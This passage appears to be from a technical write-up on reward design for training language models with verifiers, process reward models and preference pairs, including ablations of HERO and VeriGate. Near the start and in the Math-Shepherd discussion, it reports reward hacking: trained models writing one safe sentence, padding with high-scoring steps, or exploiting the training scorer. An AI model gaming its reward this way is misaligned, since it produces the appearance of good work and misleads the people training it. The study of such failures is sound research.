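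Training Qwen2.5-7B with the unsupervised process reward model also led to hacking, but in a milder form. For the equation |2n − 7| = 3, the trained model wrote one correct sentence about the two possible cases and stopped, and the process reward model scored that sentence 0.99. As in the cookie example, taking the minimum of the step scores lets a safe opening score as well as a complete solution.

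Adding the verifier on 10% of problems made little difference here. With unsupervised process rewards, the averages with and without it differed by at most 0.4 points, compared with gains of 2 to 4 points in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. With supervised process rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in one seed, hacking began earlier with the verifier than without it. Cheng and colleagues' 10% arm is therefore weak evidence that a small amount of verification prevents hacking. The results could differ because the experiments used different process reward models, learning rates or rules for choosing checkpoints.

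The 4-point lead of unsupervised process rewards over the verifier on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B is harder to interpret. The hyperparameters match, but where the reward is applied changes along with its source. Unlike the verifier, process rewards also produce updates on prompts where every answer is wrong.

### VeriGate: using step scores only when every answer fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) comes closer to separating reward source from placement. It uses the verifier's ordinary GRPO advantages when a group contains both correct and incorrect answers, and a process reward model only when every answer is wrong. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, every answer was wrong on 45.6% of MATH prompts before training. Groups in which every answer is correct still produce no update.

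In the groups where every answer is wrong, VeriGate gives each step the sum of its own score and all later ones:

$$c_{i,j}=\sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k},\qquad A_{i,j}=\frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}$$

Here r_{i,k} is the score of step k in response i, which has S_i steps, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step in the group. As in ordinary GRPO, shifting or rescaling every c in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues present this as protection against reward hacking, but padding one response with positively scored steps raises the sums in that response only, so it does not protect against the exploit that Gao and colleagues found.

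For the 1.5B model, they also ran versions that used only the process reward model, and versions that multiplied the step scores into one reward per response. These are averages over six tests, calculated from their results:

| When the process reward model supplies the reward | One score per response | Score at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| Only when every answer is wrong | 26.7 | 27.8 |

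GRPO with the verifier alone averaged 24.8. Training with the process reward model averaged less than this when the model was used on every prompt, but more when it was used only on prompts where the verifier gave no update. This was true both with one score per response and with step scores. Restricting the model to those prompts raised the average by 16.7 points with one score per response and by 6.1 points with step scores. These gains come from changing which source supplies the reward on each prompt.

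Moving from one score per response to step scores added 11.6 points when the process reward model was always on, but only 1.1 points under VeriGate's rule. These differences aren't due only to where the scores are applied, because the formula also changes from a product for the single score to sums for the step scores. A cleaner comparison would use the same formula in both cases and vary only whether the result goes to the whole response or to individual steps.

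In a separate test, Agrawal and colleagues found a similarly small advantage when they trained only on prompts that the model still failed in every attempt after one epoch of GRPO. Step scores beat the single score by 1.4 points on the hard MATH prompts and 1.8 points on the hard GSM8K prompts. All of these differences are between single runs, so an advantage of 1 or 2 points could be noise.

The paper's headline gains, about 20% for the 1.5B model and 12% for the 7B model, are averages of the relative gains on each test. VeriGate beat ordinary GRPO by 3.0 percentage points with the 1.5B model and 1.6 with the 7B model. More than two-thirds of the 1.5B gain came from AMC. Dr. GRPO, which changes the algorithm's normalisation but keeps the verifier's reward, gained 1.8 points by itself.

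Agrawal and colleagues also scored the trained models' responses with Math-Shepherd, a process reward model they had not used to train these models. The model trained on a single combined score averaged 0.51 on the training scorer but only 0.03 on Math-Shepherd, while VeriGate's model averaged 0.20 on the training scorer and 0.14 on Math-Shepherd. The combined-score model's large drop suggests that it learned to exploit the training scorer. A second scorer is a useful check in any arm with a learned reward, though it may share some of the first one's mistakes.

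None of these four experiments on mathematics included an arm that gave each step its own verifier-based score. In one test, Agrawal and colleagues added the verifier's reward to the process score at every step, but it was the same final verdict each time, and giving it more weight brought no consistent gain. One obstacle to separate scores is the computation they require. With eight responses per prompt, ten steps per response and eight completions from each step, the trainer would have to sample 640 extra completions for every prompt. Without that arm, a verifier's advantage over a process reward model could reflect more reliable scores, but where the process reward model does better, the reason could be that it rewards individual steps, which might help a verifier just as much.

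## Finding out which part of a mixed reward does the work

HERO's combination of verifier and reward model beat the verifier alone by as much as 9.4 points on average test scores, but that lead doesn't prove that the reward model supplied useful information. Adding a second score to a verifier's reward changes several things at once. It ranks responses that the verifier scores the same, and it produces updates for prompts that would otherwise have none. It may also give some prompts more weight than others, or make the total reward larger relative to the KL penalty. Each possible cause has an ablation that tests it:

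| Possible cause of the gain | Ablation | Result if this cause explains the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model ranks responses usefully | Shuffle its scores among responses with the same verifier label | Gain disappears |
| The reward model produces updates in zero-variance groups | Ignore its scores in those groups | Gain disappears |
| The combination rule gives some prompts more weight | Remove the weights | Gain disappears |
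| The total reward is larger | Replace the reward model's score with a second copy of the verifier's | Gain remains |
| One source does all the work | Remove the other source | Gain remains |

Changing the reward model's weight, or swapping in a better or worse one, tests whether the gain grows with its influence or its accuracy.

### Removing one source

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, removed the reward model from a combined reward for robot policies. Their reward models score camera images of a robot at work. In one condition, they multiplied this score by the output of a second network, trained on simulator records of which attempts succeeded. They call this network a verifier, but its only input is camera features and it returns a probability, so it is a correctness classifier in the terms used here.

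In these runs, training changed only how often a frozen robot policy received each of 24 fixed noise inputs. The table gives successes in 64 attempts:

| Task and algorithm | Before training | Reward model | Classifier | Product of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, GRPO, run 1 | 12 | 4 | 55 | 56 |
| Drawer, GRPO, run 2 | 10 | 4 | 53 | 52 |
| Stacking, PPO, run 1 | 20 | 6 | 63 | 63 |
| Stacking, PPO, run 2 | 24 | 3 | 57 | 57 |
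| Stacking, GRPO, run 1 | 15 | 2 | 50 | 52 |
| Stacking, GRPO, run 2 | 22 | 5 | 55 | 52 |

The product did far better than the reward model alone, but the classifier alone did about as well as the product. The interaction is still positive in every row, from +5 to +21, because the reward model alone made the policy worse than it was before training, and the classifier prevented that damage. The last two columns, not the interaction, show what the reward model adds.

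The result was the same when PPO trained all 252 million parameters of the network that generates the drawer robot's movements. Across five or six runs per arm, success rose by 15.8 points with the classifier and 15.5 with the product, a difference of −0.3 points (95% interval about ±2.2). This is good evidence against a large benefit from the reward model.

HERO's reward model may still be useful, because HERO's rule-based verifier lacks two advantages that the drawer classifier had. The classifier's probabilities almost never tie, so the robot reward model had no zero-variance groups to fill. The classifier had also learned from attempts by earlier policies trained against the reward model, so it had probably seen many of that model's mistakes.

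Removing sources one at a time can also hide a contribution. If two sources overlap completely, removing either one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both loses the whole gain. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026) describes a reward for open-ended answers with a content part and a style part. Removing the content part lowered the average on five tests from 31.1 to 18.1, while removing the style part lowered it only to 28.3. Style therefore adds 2.8 points when content is present, but it might add more on its own.

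The choice of test also affects how useful a component appears. In *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026), adding code-based checks to two model-based scores raised the validation reward on IFEval. IFEval consists of instructions that code can check, so it favours code-based checks more than a test of writing quality would.

### Shuffling the reward model's scores

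Shuffling the reward-model scores removes their information about individual responses but leaves the rest of the reward intact. For each prompt, the trainer randomly reassigns the scores among the responses that the verifier accepted and, separately, among those it rejected.

Here is one shuffle of eight answers to the cookie problem, with HERO's bands set to 0.05 and invented scores:

| Response | Verifier | Own score | Advantage | Shuffled score | Advantage |
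|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, A | 1 | 7 | +1.84 | 4 | +1.61 |
| Correct, B | 1 | 4 | +1.61 | 7 | +1.84 |
| Wrong, C | 0 | 5 | −0.46 | 1 | −0.64 |
| Wrong, D | 0 | 4 | −0.51 | 3 | −0.55 |
| Wrong, E | 0 | 3 | −0.55 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Wrong, F | 0 | 2 | −0.60 | 5 | −0.46 |
| Wrong, G | 0 | 1 | −0.64 | 4 | −0.51 |
| Wrong, H | 0 | 0 | −0.69 | 2 | −0.60 |

Both advantage columns contain the same eight numbers, attached to different responses. Shuffling doesn't change the mean reward, its spread, or HERO's weight for the prompt, which depends only on the spread of the reward-model scores. Over many shuffles, the advantage averages +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one, the same as with the verifier alone.

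The shuffle makes little difference in this group, because the advantages of the wrong answers differ by at most 0.23. It matters much more when all eight answers are wrong. If their scores are equally spaced, the advantages run from +1.53 to −1.53, and the shuffle assigns them at random. The shuffled arm still makes an update for every such prompt, and on a model like Qwen2.5-Math, random rewards alone might raise the score.

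The shuffled arm divides HERO's lead over the verifier arm into two parts. HERO's score minus the shuffled arm's score measures the value of the reward model's ranking. The shuffled arm's score minus the verifier arm's score measures the effect of everything else, including the extra updates and the prompt weights. With easy-to-verify training data, HERO leads the verifier by 3.7 points on the easy tests (62.0 against 58.3). The ranking would account for 3.5 of those points if a shuffled arm scored 58.5, but only 0.5 if it scored 61.5.

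The trainer should draw a new random order for every group and allow scores to stay in place. If every score had to move, two correct answers would always swap scores, which would reverse the reward model's ranking instead of removing it.

A rule-based verifier also rejects some correct answers, and the reward model may help by scoring these above the wrong ones. The shuffle removes this benefit along with any credit for partly correct work. To separate the two effects, an experimenter could also label the responses with a stronger checker and shuffle scores only among responses that match on both labels. Correct answers that the verifier rejected would then keep any average advantage over wrong ones. If most of the gain survives this shuffle but not the original, the reward model helped mainly by compensating for the verifier's errors.

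HERO's published ablations do not include a shuffle. Whether another team has run one on a mixed reward is uncertain.

### HERO's published ablations

Tao and colleagues changed HERO's other components one at a time, using Qwen3-4B and easy-to-verify training data. The paper calls its second set of results "hard-to-verify", but HERO's 73.2 there is its score on HardVerify-Math alone:

| Version | Average of four easy tests | HardVerify-Math |
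|---|---|---|
| Full HERO (bands of 0.05, 7B reward model) | 62.0 | 73.2 |
| No prompt weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Reward-model scores for incorrect responses only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
| Reward-model scores for correct responses only | 60.3 | 65.2 |
| Reward-model scores for neither | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Bands of 0.1 | 60.3 | 69.8 |
| Bands of 0.2 | 59.4 | 68.6 |
| 72B reward model | 62.8 | 71.4 |
| Equal-weight sum of the two rewards | 58.7 | 61.4 |
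| Verifier alone | 58.3 | 61.0 |

On HardVerify-Math, the difference between two scores has a standard error of up to about 4 points from sampling alone. The 11-point gap between full HERO and the version without reward-model scores is probably real, but many of the smaller gaps could be noise.

**Prompt weights.** With the settings in the paper's appendix, HERO's weight for a prompt is

$$w=0.4+\frac{2.6}{1+e^{-6(\sigma-\bar\sigma)}}$$

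where σ is the standard deviation of the scores for this prompt and σ̄ is its running average. A prompt with average spread gets a weight of 1.7. If its spread is half a point above average it gets 2.88, and if it is half a point below, 0.52.

Removing the weights lowered the easy-test average by 1.2 points and the HardVerify-Math score by 3.8. If the code multiplies the rewards, as the paper's formula does, GRPO's normalisation cancels the weights, so these differences are noise.

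If the weights apply to the advantages instead, as the paper's term "advantage reweighting" suggests, they also make the average update larger, since a typical weight is 1.7 rather than 1. Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels such a constant factor, but a stricter ablation would shuffle the weights among the prompts in a batch. Shuffling would keep the average weight the same and remove only the link between a prompt's weight and the spread of its scores.

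In HERO, using reward-model scores only for incorrect responses added 2.0 points on the easy tests and 6.2 on HardVerify-Math. Using them only for correct responses added 0.9 and 3.0. Together with the runs that used the scores for neither and for both, these form a two-by-two design. The interactions are small, at −0.3 on the easy tests and +1.8 on HardVerify-Math.

Tao and colleagues conclude that graded scores matter more for incorrect responses, because there are many ways to be wrong. But grading incorrect responses also produces updates for prompts where every response is wrong, just as grading correct responses produces updates for prompts where every response is right. The difference could therefore reflect how often the model's responses to a prompt were all wrong or all right, or how useful the updates for harder prompts were.

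The version that uses reward-model scores for neither should resemble the verifier-only arm, yet it scored about a point higher on both tests. This may be because it kept the prompt weights, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did.

GRPO's normalisation cancels the band's width in zero-variance groups, so wider bands increase the reward model's influence only in groups with both correct and incorrect answers. With easy-to-verify data, wider bands lowered both scores.

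The much lower scores of the equal-weight sum support the same interpretation. In a zero-variance group, only the reward-model scores differ, so the sum and HERO give the same advantages (apart from any prompt weights). In a group with both correct and incorrect answers, a high reward-model score can outweigh the verifier's score in the sum, but HERO's narrow bands prevent this. I suspect the reward model helps HERO mainly in zero-variance groups and does some harm in other groups when it has too much influence.

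Two things weaken this conclusion. On mixed training data, bands of 0.1 gave the best scores, 58.8 on the easy tests and 71.4 on HardVerify-Math. Bands of 0.05 gave 56.4 and 68.8, and bands of 0.2 gave 58.1 and 69.6. The argument also assumes that the code divides by the standard deviation. Without that division, a band of 0.05 would make the updates in zero-variance groups very small, and a wider band would make them larger.

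Masking the reward model in some groups would test the explanation directly. One mask would turn it off in zero-variance groups, and the other would leave it on only there. Together with the verifier alone and full HERO, these make another two-by-two design, with the reward model on or off in each kind of group. Tao and colleagues did not report either mask. Agrawal and colleagues' VeriGate is close to the second mask. It used a process reward model only when every answer was wrong, and did somewhat better than the verifier alone.

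The size of the total reward probably doesn't explain HERO's gain on Qwen3-4B, because those runs used GRPO without a KL penalty. The test with a second copy of the verifier's reward would be worth running under PPO with a KL penalty.

Replacing the 7-billion-parameter reward model with a 72-billion-parameter one raised the easy-test average by 0.8 points and lowered the HardVerify-Math score by 1.8. Tao and colleagues take this as evidence that HERO's gains come from its formula, not from the size of the reward model. That is a reasonable conclusion about size, but a larger reward model isn't necessarily better at ranking these answers. The comparison would be better evidence of how much accurate ranking matters if they had first measured how well each model ranked the same responses.

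### Making a reward source worse on purpose

Making a reward source worse by a known amount is easier than finding one that is better by a known amount. Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on GSM8K with GRPO and flipped 10% of the verifier's labels. Training still achieved 91% of the attainable gain with one seed and 106% with the other. With a verifier that checked only the format, training achieved 16–30% of that gain, so it depended on information about correctness but tolerated a fair amount of random error.

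The same flipped labels reduced the gain more when Hou used the verifier to choose among finished answers, leaving only 57% of it. A single wrong label can decide which answer is chosen, whereas training averages over many labels. A reward source's accuracy at picking the best answer may therefore be a poor predictor of how useful it is in training.

Shuffling can also degrade a reward model gradually. The trainer could run four arms, shuffling the scores in a randomly chosen 0%, 25%, 50% and 100% of groups. If the ranking matters, the trained model should score lower as the share of shuffled groups rises. A steady decline across four arms would be more convincing than a small difference between two.

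### When each prompt gets only one kind of reward

Many training recipes send checkable prompts to a verifier and open-ended prompts to a reward model, so no response gets a score from both. This is a sensible way to train a general assistant, but it makes the effects of the reward source hard to separate from those of the task.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems from NuminaMath and user requests from WildChat. They used online DPO, which samples new responses during training and builds preference pairs from them. For mathematics, the verifier's labels supplied one correct and one incorrect response. For chat, the pair consisted of the responses that the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored highest and lowest. The last two columns below are tests of open-ended requests,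 with GPT-4o as the judge:

| Training | MATH-500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 58.7 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 35.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat first, then mathematics | 54.7 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics first, then chat | 33.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics and chat together kept nearly all the gain in mathematics and did better on the chat tests than training on chat alone. The usual formula gives an interaction of +11.0 on MATH-500, because chat training lowered the score by 12.4 points by itself but by only 1.4 when combined with mathematics training. This is useful to know when building a model, but it doesn't isolate the interaction between the verifier and the reward model, because each was used with its own set of prompts.

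The arms also trained for different lengths. The chat-only run used 1,000 prompts and 1,500 steps. The joint run used 50,000 chat prompts and 100,000 mathematics problems, and lasted up to 15,000 steps. The joint run's better chat scores could come from more chat training.

That can't be the full explanation, because the run that trained on chat first and mathematics second also improved on the chat tests, from 62.8 to 71.9 and from 50.4 to 62.3, without any new chat prompts. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that the chat tests contain some mathematics and coding questions, where the verifier's signal would help. But the mathematics problems or the extra training might have helped just as much under a different reward.

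*HuatuoGPT-3* (2026) has the same problem in medicine. Its verifier arm trained on 10,000 multiple-choice questions and scored 64.5% on Medbullets, a multiple-choice test, but 24.2% on the open-ended HealthBench. Its rubric arm, which rewards answers for meeting written criteria, trained on 10,000 open-ended tasks and scored 44.8% on Medbullets and 63.7% on HealthBench. The mixed arm trained on all 20,000 and had the best overall balance, which the paper attributes to complementary rewards. But each single arm did best on the type of question it had practised, and the mixed arm had twice as much data, so the training data could also explain these results.

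Comparing rewards on the same prompts avoids this confusion. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) comes closer to such a comparison. One arm trained on an even mix of mathematics and chat prompts and scored both with the same reward model. Another used a verifier for the mathematics half and the reward model for the chat half. If the prompts and the amount of training match, these arms differ only in the reward for mathematics.

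According to the paper, using one reward model for everything kept the gains in mathematics and added most of the gains on open-ended tasks. Training with the reward model on chat prompts alone also improved both mathematics and open-ended tasks, whereas Lanchantin and colleagues' chat-only run made mathematics much worse. The two papers used different reward models, so knowing that a run used chat prompts and a reward model isn't enough to predict its effect on mathematics.

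A full test would keep the chat prompts and their reward model the same in every arm and vary only the reward on the mathematics prompts. The four arms would use the verifier, the reward model, a combination of the two such as HERO's, and a random reward. Any difference in chat scores between the arms would then come from the reward on mathematics, not from the presence of mathematics problems. The same test can't be run on the chat prompts, because they have no answers for a verifier to check.

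Randomly assigning rewards to checkable prompts within a single run also breaks the link between reward and task. PURE did this in its combined arm by adding the verifier's reward on a random 10% of problems. The experimenter should still record how many prompts produce updates under each reward. Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip roughly half of the mathematics prompts in each batch because the sampled answers were all correct or all wrong. A reward model would have produced a pair for nearly all of those prompts.

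## Turning correctness labels into preference pairs

An arm trained on preference pairs may differ from one trained on a verifier's 1s and 0s because the pairs contain different information, or only because training uses pairs differently. An experimenter can separate these explanations by training another arm on the verifier's labels converted into pairs, which changes the format but not the source. Before running that arm, it helps to know how much difference the conversion alone makes.

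The procedure has four steps:

1. Sample G responses to a prompt.
2. Label each one with the verifier. Call the number of correct responses k.
3. Pair each correct response with each incorrect one, with the correct one as the chosen response. This gives k(G − k) pairs, or none if k is 0 or G.
4. Keep all the pairs or a subset.

In the cookie problem, two correct answers and six wrong ones give 12 pairs. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure on mathematics and coding problems. In each of three rounds, the researchers sampled 16 solutions per problem, labelled them by final answer or by test cases, and drew pairs from all combinations of a correct and an incorrect solution. They trained a reward model (which they call a "verifier") on these pairs to rank finished solutions.

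### Equal weights give the same update as centred rewards

Write g_i for the gradient of the log-probability of response i, which is the direction that makes that response more likely. If every pair pushes its correct response up and its incorrect one down with equal weight, each pair contributes g_c − g_r. A correct response appears in G − k pairs and an incorrect one in k pairs, so the sum over all pairs is

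$$\sum_{c}\sum_{r}(g_c-g_r)=(G-k)\sum_{c}g_c\;-\;k\sum_{r}g_r$$

Subtracting the mean, k/G, from the 0/1 rewards gives each correct response 1 − k/G = (G − k)/G and each incorrect one −k/G. Multiplying these by G gives G − k and −k, the same weights as in the summed pair update. The summed pair update is therefore exactly G times the update from mean-centred rewards.

In the cookie problem, each correct answer appears in six pairs and each wrong answer in two, so the weights are +6 and −2. The centred rewards are +0.75 and −0.25, which give the same weights when multiplied by eight. The factor of eight acts like a larger learning rate, and Adam largely cancels it.

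The same algebra works for continuous scores if each pair's weight is the difference between its two scores:

$$\sum_{i<j}(r_i-r_j)(g_i-g_j)=G\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)\,g_i$$

*Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) generalizes this result by proving that GRPO's gradient estimate is an average over all pairs of responses in the group, known as a U-statistic. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that including a response's own reward in the group mean shrinks the expected gradient to (G − 1)/G of its true value. Comparing each response's reward with the mean reward of the other seven corrects this. In the cookie problem, the results are 6/7 and −2/7, which are the pair weights divided by seven.

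Pairing alone therefore changes nothing. If a pair-trained arm and a centred-reward arm use the same labels but give different results, the cause must be the logistic loss, the reference model, the choice of pairs, stale responses, or differences in how the two algorithms treat tokens.

### What DPO's gradient adds

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the gradient of DPO's loss for one pair as

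$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_r-\hat r_c)\,(g_c-g_r),\qquad \hat r=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The last bracket is the equal-weight pair update. The only new part is the factor σ(r̂_r − r̂_c), where the implicit reward r̂ measures how much more probable the model makes a response than the reference model does. The factor is large when the model ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly.

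If training starts from the reference model, every implicit reward is zero and every pair gets a factor of ½. DPO's first step on all the pairs therefore points in exactly the same direction as the centred-reward update. After that the weights spread out. In this example, with invented implicit rewards, the model has already learned to favour correct answer A and, mistakenly, wrong answer C:

| Response | Implicit reward | Weight if every pair counts ½ | Weight under DPO |
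|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, A | 2 | +3.00 | +1.10 |
| Correct, B | 0 | +3.00 | +3.38 |
| Wrong, C | 2 | −1.00 | −1.38 |
| Wrong, D to H (each) | 0 | −1.00 | −0.62 |

DPO now pushes B three times as hard as A, and C more than twice as hard as the other wrong answers. GRPO would give A and B the same advantage. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) criticises GRPO for this, because the credit it gives a correct response depends on the pass rate and not on how well the model already separates that response from the incorrect ones.

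The weights can grow apart quickly because log-probabilities add up over tokens. If each token of a 200-token correct answer becomes 5% more probable and the wrong answer does not change, the log-ratio gap is 200 × ln 1.05 ≈ 9.8. With β = 0.1, the factor falls from 0.5 to 0.27. The logistic loss therefore has little effect in a short run that stays close to the reference model, but a much larger effect over repeated passes through the same pairs.

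The weighting factor may also be essential for those repeated passes. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without it. This is probably because equal-weight updates keep lowering the log-probability of the same stored wrong answers, and a log-probability has no lower limit. With fresh sampling, an answer that has become very unlikely stops appearing, so the updates no longer lower its probability.

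The reference model affects DPO training only through the implicit rewards. It can shrink a pair's weight almost to zero but never make it negative, so DPO does not pull the model back towards the reference as a KL penalty does. If training starts from a checkpoint other than the reference, the pairs have unequal weights from the first step.

The same β does not constrain the two arms equally. With a 0/1 reward and β = 0.1, the optimum of the KL-penalised objective multiplies the starting odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a reward gap of 1 means that the better response wins 73% of comparisons. With a verifier, the correct response wins every time, which corresponds to an infinite gap. DPO's loss on such a pair keeps falling as the gap grows, so only the pair's shrinking gradient weight and the end of training limit the gap.

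*Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) notes that the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses also grows when both responses become less probable and the rejected one falls further. A growing gap therefore does not guarantee that correct answers become more probable, so an experimenter should log the two log-probabilities separately.

The original GRPO also averages over the tokens of each response, while DPO sums over them. *GAW-PO* (2026) points out that standard DPO gives every token of a rejected response the same contribution, whether or not that token caused the rejection. GRPO's averaging gives each token of a 400-token wrong answer a quarter of the weight it would get in a 100-token one, whereas DPO does not scale the weight down with length. This difference does not come from using pairs, and summing over tokens in both arms removes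 it.

### Which pairs to keep

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, write that people collecting human preferences commonly label either one pair of responses per prompt or all pairs. They propose generating many responses and paying people to compare only the most informative pairs, and they prove that the choice of pairs affects the final DPO policy. The choice still matters with a verifier, even though labelling more pairs takes almost no extra work, since checking eight responses can give up to 16 pairs.

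Keeping every pair preserves the +6 and −2 weights. But the 12 cookie pairs come from only eight labelled responses, so they are not independent. If the trainer splits the pairs at random into training and validation sets, the same responses will appear in both, and validation accuracy will look too good. Splitting by prompt avoids this.

If the trainer forms one pair per prompt by picking a correct and a wrong answer at random, each correct answer to the cookie prompt gets an average weight of 1/2 and each wrong one gets −1/6. The ratio is still 3 to 1, so the random choice adds noise without changing the average update direction for that prompt.

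Pairing the best response with the worst can change what the correctness labels teach. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, score each attempt at a tool-using task by its correctness, minus up to 0.05 for tool calls and up to 0.05 for length. They then pair the highest-scoring attempt with the lowest. A correct attempt always beats an incorrect one, but the preferred attempt also tends to be shorter and use fewer tool calls, so the pair teaches efficiency too. If every attempt is correct, the rule can still produce a pair that differs only in efficiency. This suits their goal of training efficient agents, but in a reward-swap experiment it would add a second signal to the correctness labels.

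**Matching for length.** Wrong answers are often longer than correct ones, so a model trained on the pairs may learn to be brief. Pairing responses of similar length reduces this, but it discards pairs unevenly. Suppose the two correct cookie answers have 60 and 80 tokens, and the wrong ones have 65, 85, 150, 160, 200 and 240. Allowing a difference of at most 20 tokens leaves three of the 12 pairs. The correct answers get weights of +1 and +2, the two shortest wrong answers get −2 and −1, and the other four get zero. If the long answers ramble because the model's reasoning failed, matching also removes some of the evidence about correctness.

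This distortion is easy to reproduce without pairs. In any set of equally weighted pairs, a response's weight is the number of pairs in which it is chosen minus the number in which it is rejected. An experimenter can use these weights as advantages in the other arm to give both arms the same selection.

Pairs built from newly sampled responses reflect what the model does now, but they require more sampling than pairs built from stored responses, and each experimental arm soon trains on different pairs. The supply of new pairs also shrinks as the model learns to solve some prompts every time, since those prompts no longer produce an incorrect response to pair with a correct one.

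Stored pairs take less compute and can be identical in every arm, but they become outdated as the model changes. If the model solved a prompt once in eight attempts when the trainer collected the data, the stored pairs give the correct answer a weight of +7 and each wrong answer −1. Once the model solves the prompt six times in eight, fresh pairs would give each correct answer +2 and each wrong answer −6. The stored pairs still apply the old weights to responses the model may no longer write. PPO and GRPO partly correct for small changes in the model through the probability ratio, but standard DPO has no such correction. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* describes a DPO variant called WPO, which gives each pair a weight that depends on the current model. WPO blocks gradients through that weight so that training cannot lower the loss just by changing the weight.

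Staleness can change the optimum as well as the speed of learning. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) characterises DPO's optimum for a given sampling strategy and reference model. When stored responses come from a different source, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training the reference model on the chosen responses to reduce its mismatch with that source.

If the two responses in a preference pair come from different sources, a network could learn to recognise the writing style as well as the error. Hosseini and colleagues added the original training solutions to their data as correct examples, so some pairs could contain a dataset solution and a sampled one. Sampling both responses from the same model avoids this problem.

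### The choice of pairs also reweights the prompts

Adding up the positive weights in a group gives a measure of how much its prompt contributes to the update. With all pairs, the total is k(G − k). Under GRPO it is √(k(G − k)), because, as *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows, each correct response has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), where p = k/G. With one pair per prompt it is always 1. For groups of eight:

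| Correct responses | All pairs | GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation | One pair per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2.65 | 1 |
| 2 | 12 | 3.46 | 1 |
| 3 | 15 | 3.87 | 1 |
| 4 | 16 | 4.00 | 1 |

Only the ratios within a column matter. When the trainer keeps all pairs, a prompt with four correct responses counts 2.3 times as much as a prompt with one (16 pairs to 7). Under GRPO it counts about 1.5 times as much, and with one pair per prompt the two count equally. Averaging the loss over each prompt's pairs gives the same weights as the last column. The totals for five, six and seven correct responses are the same as those for three, two and one, respectively.

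Sampling more solutions per problem widens the gap between problems in the number of possible pairs. Hosseini and colleagues sampled 48 solutions per problem over three rounds. A problem with 24 correct solutions would have 576 possible pairs, while a problem with one correct solution would have 47.

Papers describe this effect in ways that sound contradictory. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) finds that GRPO gives less weight to very hard and very easy prompts, while Bay and Yearick find that it gives them more. They are measuring against different baselines. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* measures the push on the gap between correct and incorrect responses, as in the table. Bay and Yearick measure the value that the training objective places on a small rise in the solve rate p. The two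 are related by

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,(\bar g_c-\bar g_r)$$

where the bars mark averages over correct and incorrect responses. The same push on the gap moves the solve rate less when p is near 0 or 1.

With this relation, each column of the table corresponds to an objective, at least for large groups. Weighting all pairs equally raises p itself. Bay and Yearick show that GRPO raises 2 arcsin √p. By the same calculation, using one pair per prompt raises the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). A small rise in p on a prompt the model solves one time in eight adds as much to the first objective as the same rise on a prompt it solves half the time. It adds 1.5 times as much to GRPO's objective and 2.3 times as much to the log-odds.

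It is an open question which weighting is best. Lambert notes that dropping the division by the standard deviation gives less weight to questions with only a few correct answers, which may be the most useful for training. A reward-swap experiment needs the weighting to match, and giving each pair a weight of 1/√(k(G − k)) reproduces GRPO's advantages exactly. In the cookie problem, each of the 12 pairs gets 0.289, so a correct answer gets 6 × 0.289 = +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58.

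### How far GRPO and DPO are the same

Several papers argue that GRPO is already a form of preference training. The best known, *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), rewrites GRPO's objective for 0/1 rewards as the average over correct responses minus the average over incorrect ones, multiplied by √(p(1 − p)). It concludes that GRPO and DPO optimise the same underlying objective and differ mainly in whether the data is fresh or stored. *DisCO* (2025) derives the same weight and compares the rest of the objective to maximising AUC, the probability that a random correct response scores above a random incorrect one. It adds that removing the division by the standard deviation still leaves each prompt weighted by p(1 − p).

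These derivations agree with the algebra above, but they support a weaker claim than "GRPO is DPO". Wu and colleagues call a loss contrastive if it pushes positive samples up and negative samples down, with coefficients that depend on the loss. GRPO and DPO both fit that definition, but their coefficients differ. Truong and colleagues argue that DPO shares GRPO's pairwise direction and can serve as a more efficient replacement. The direction is the same for each pair, but in a sum over many pairs, different positive weights can change the overall direction, as they do for answers A and B above.

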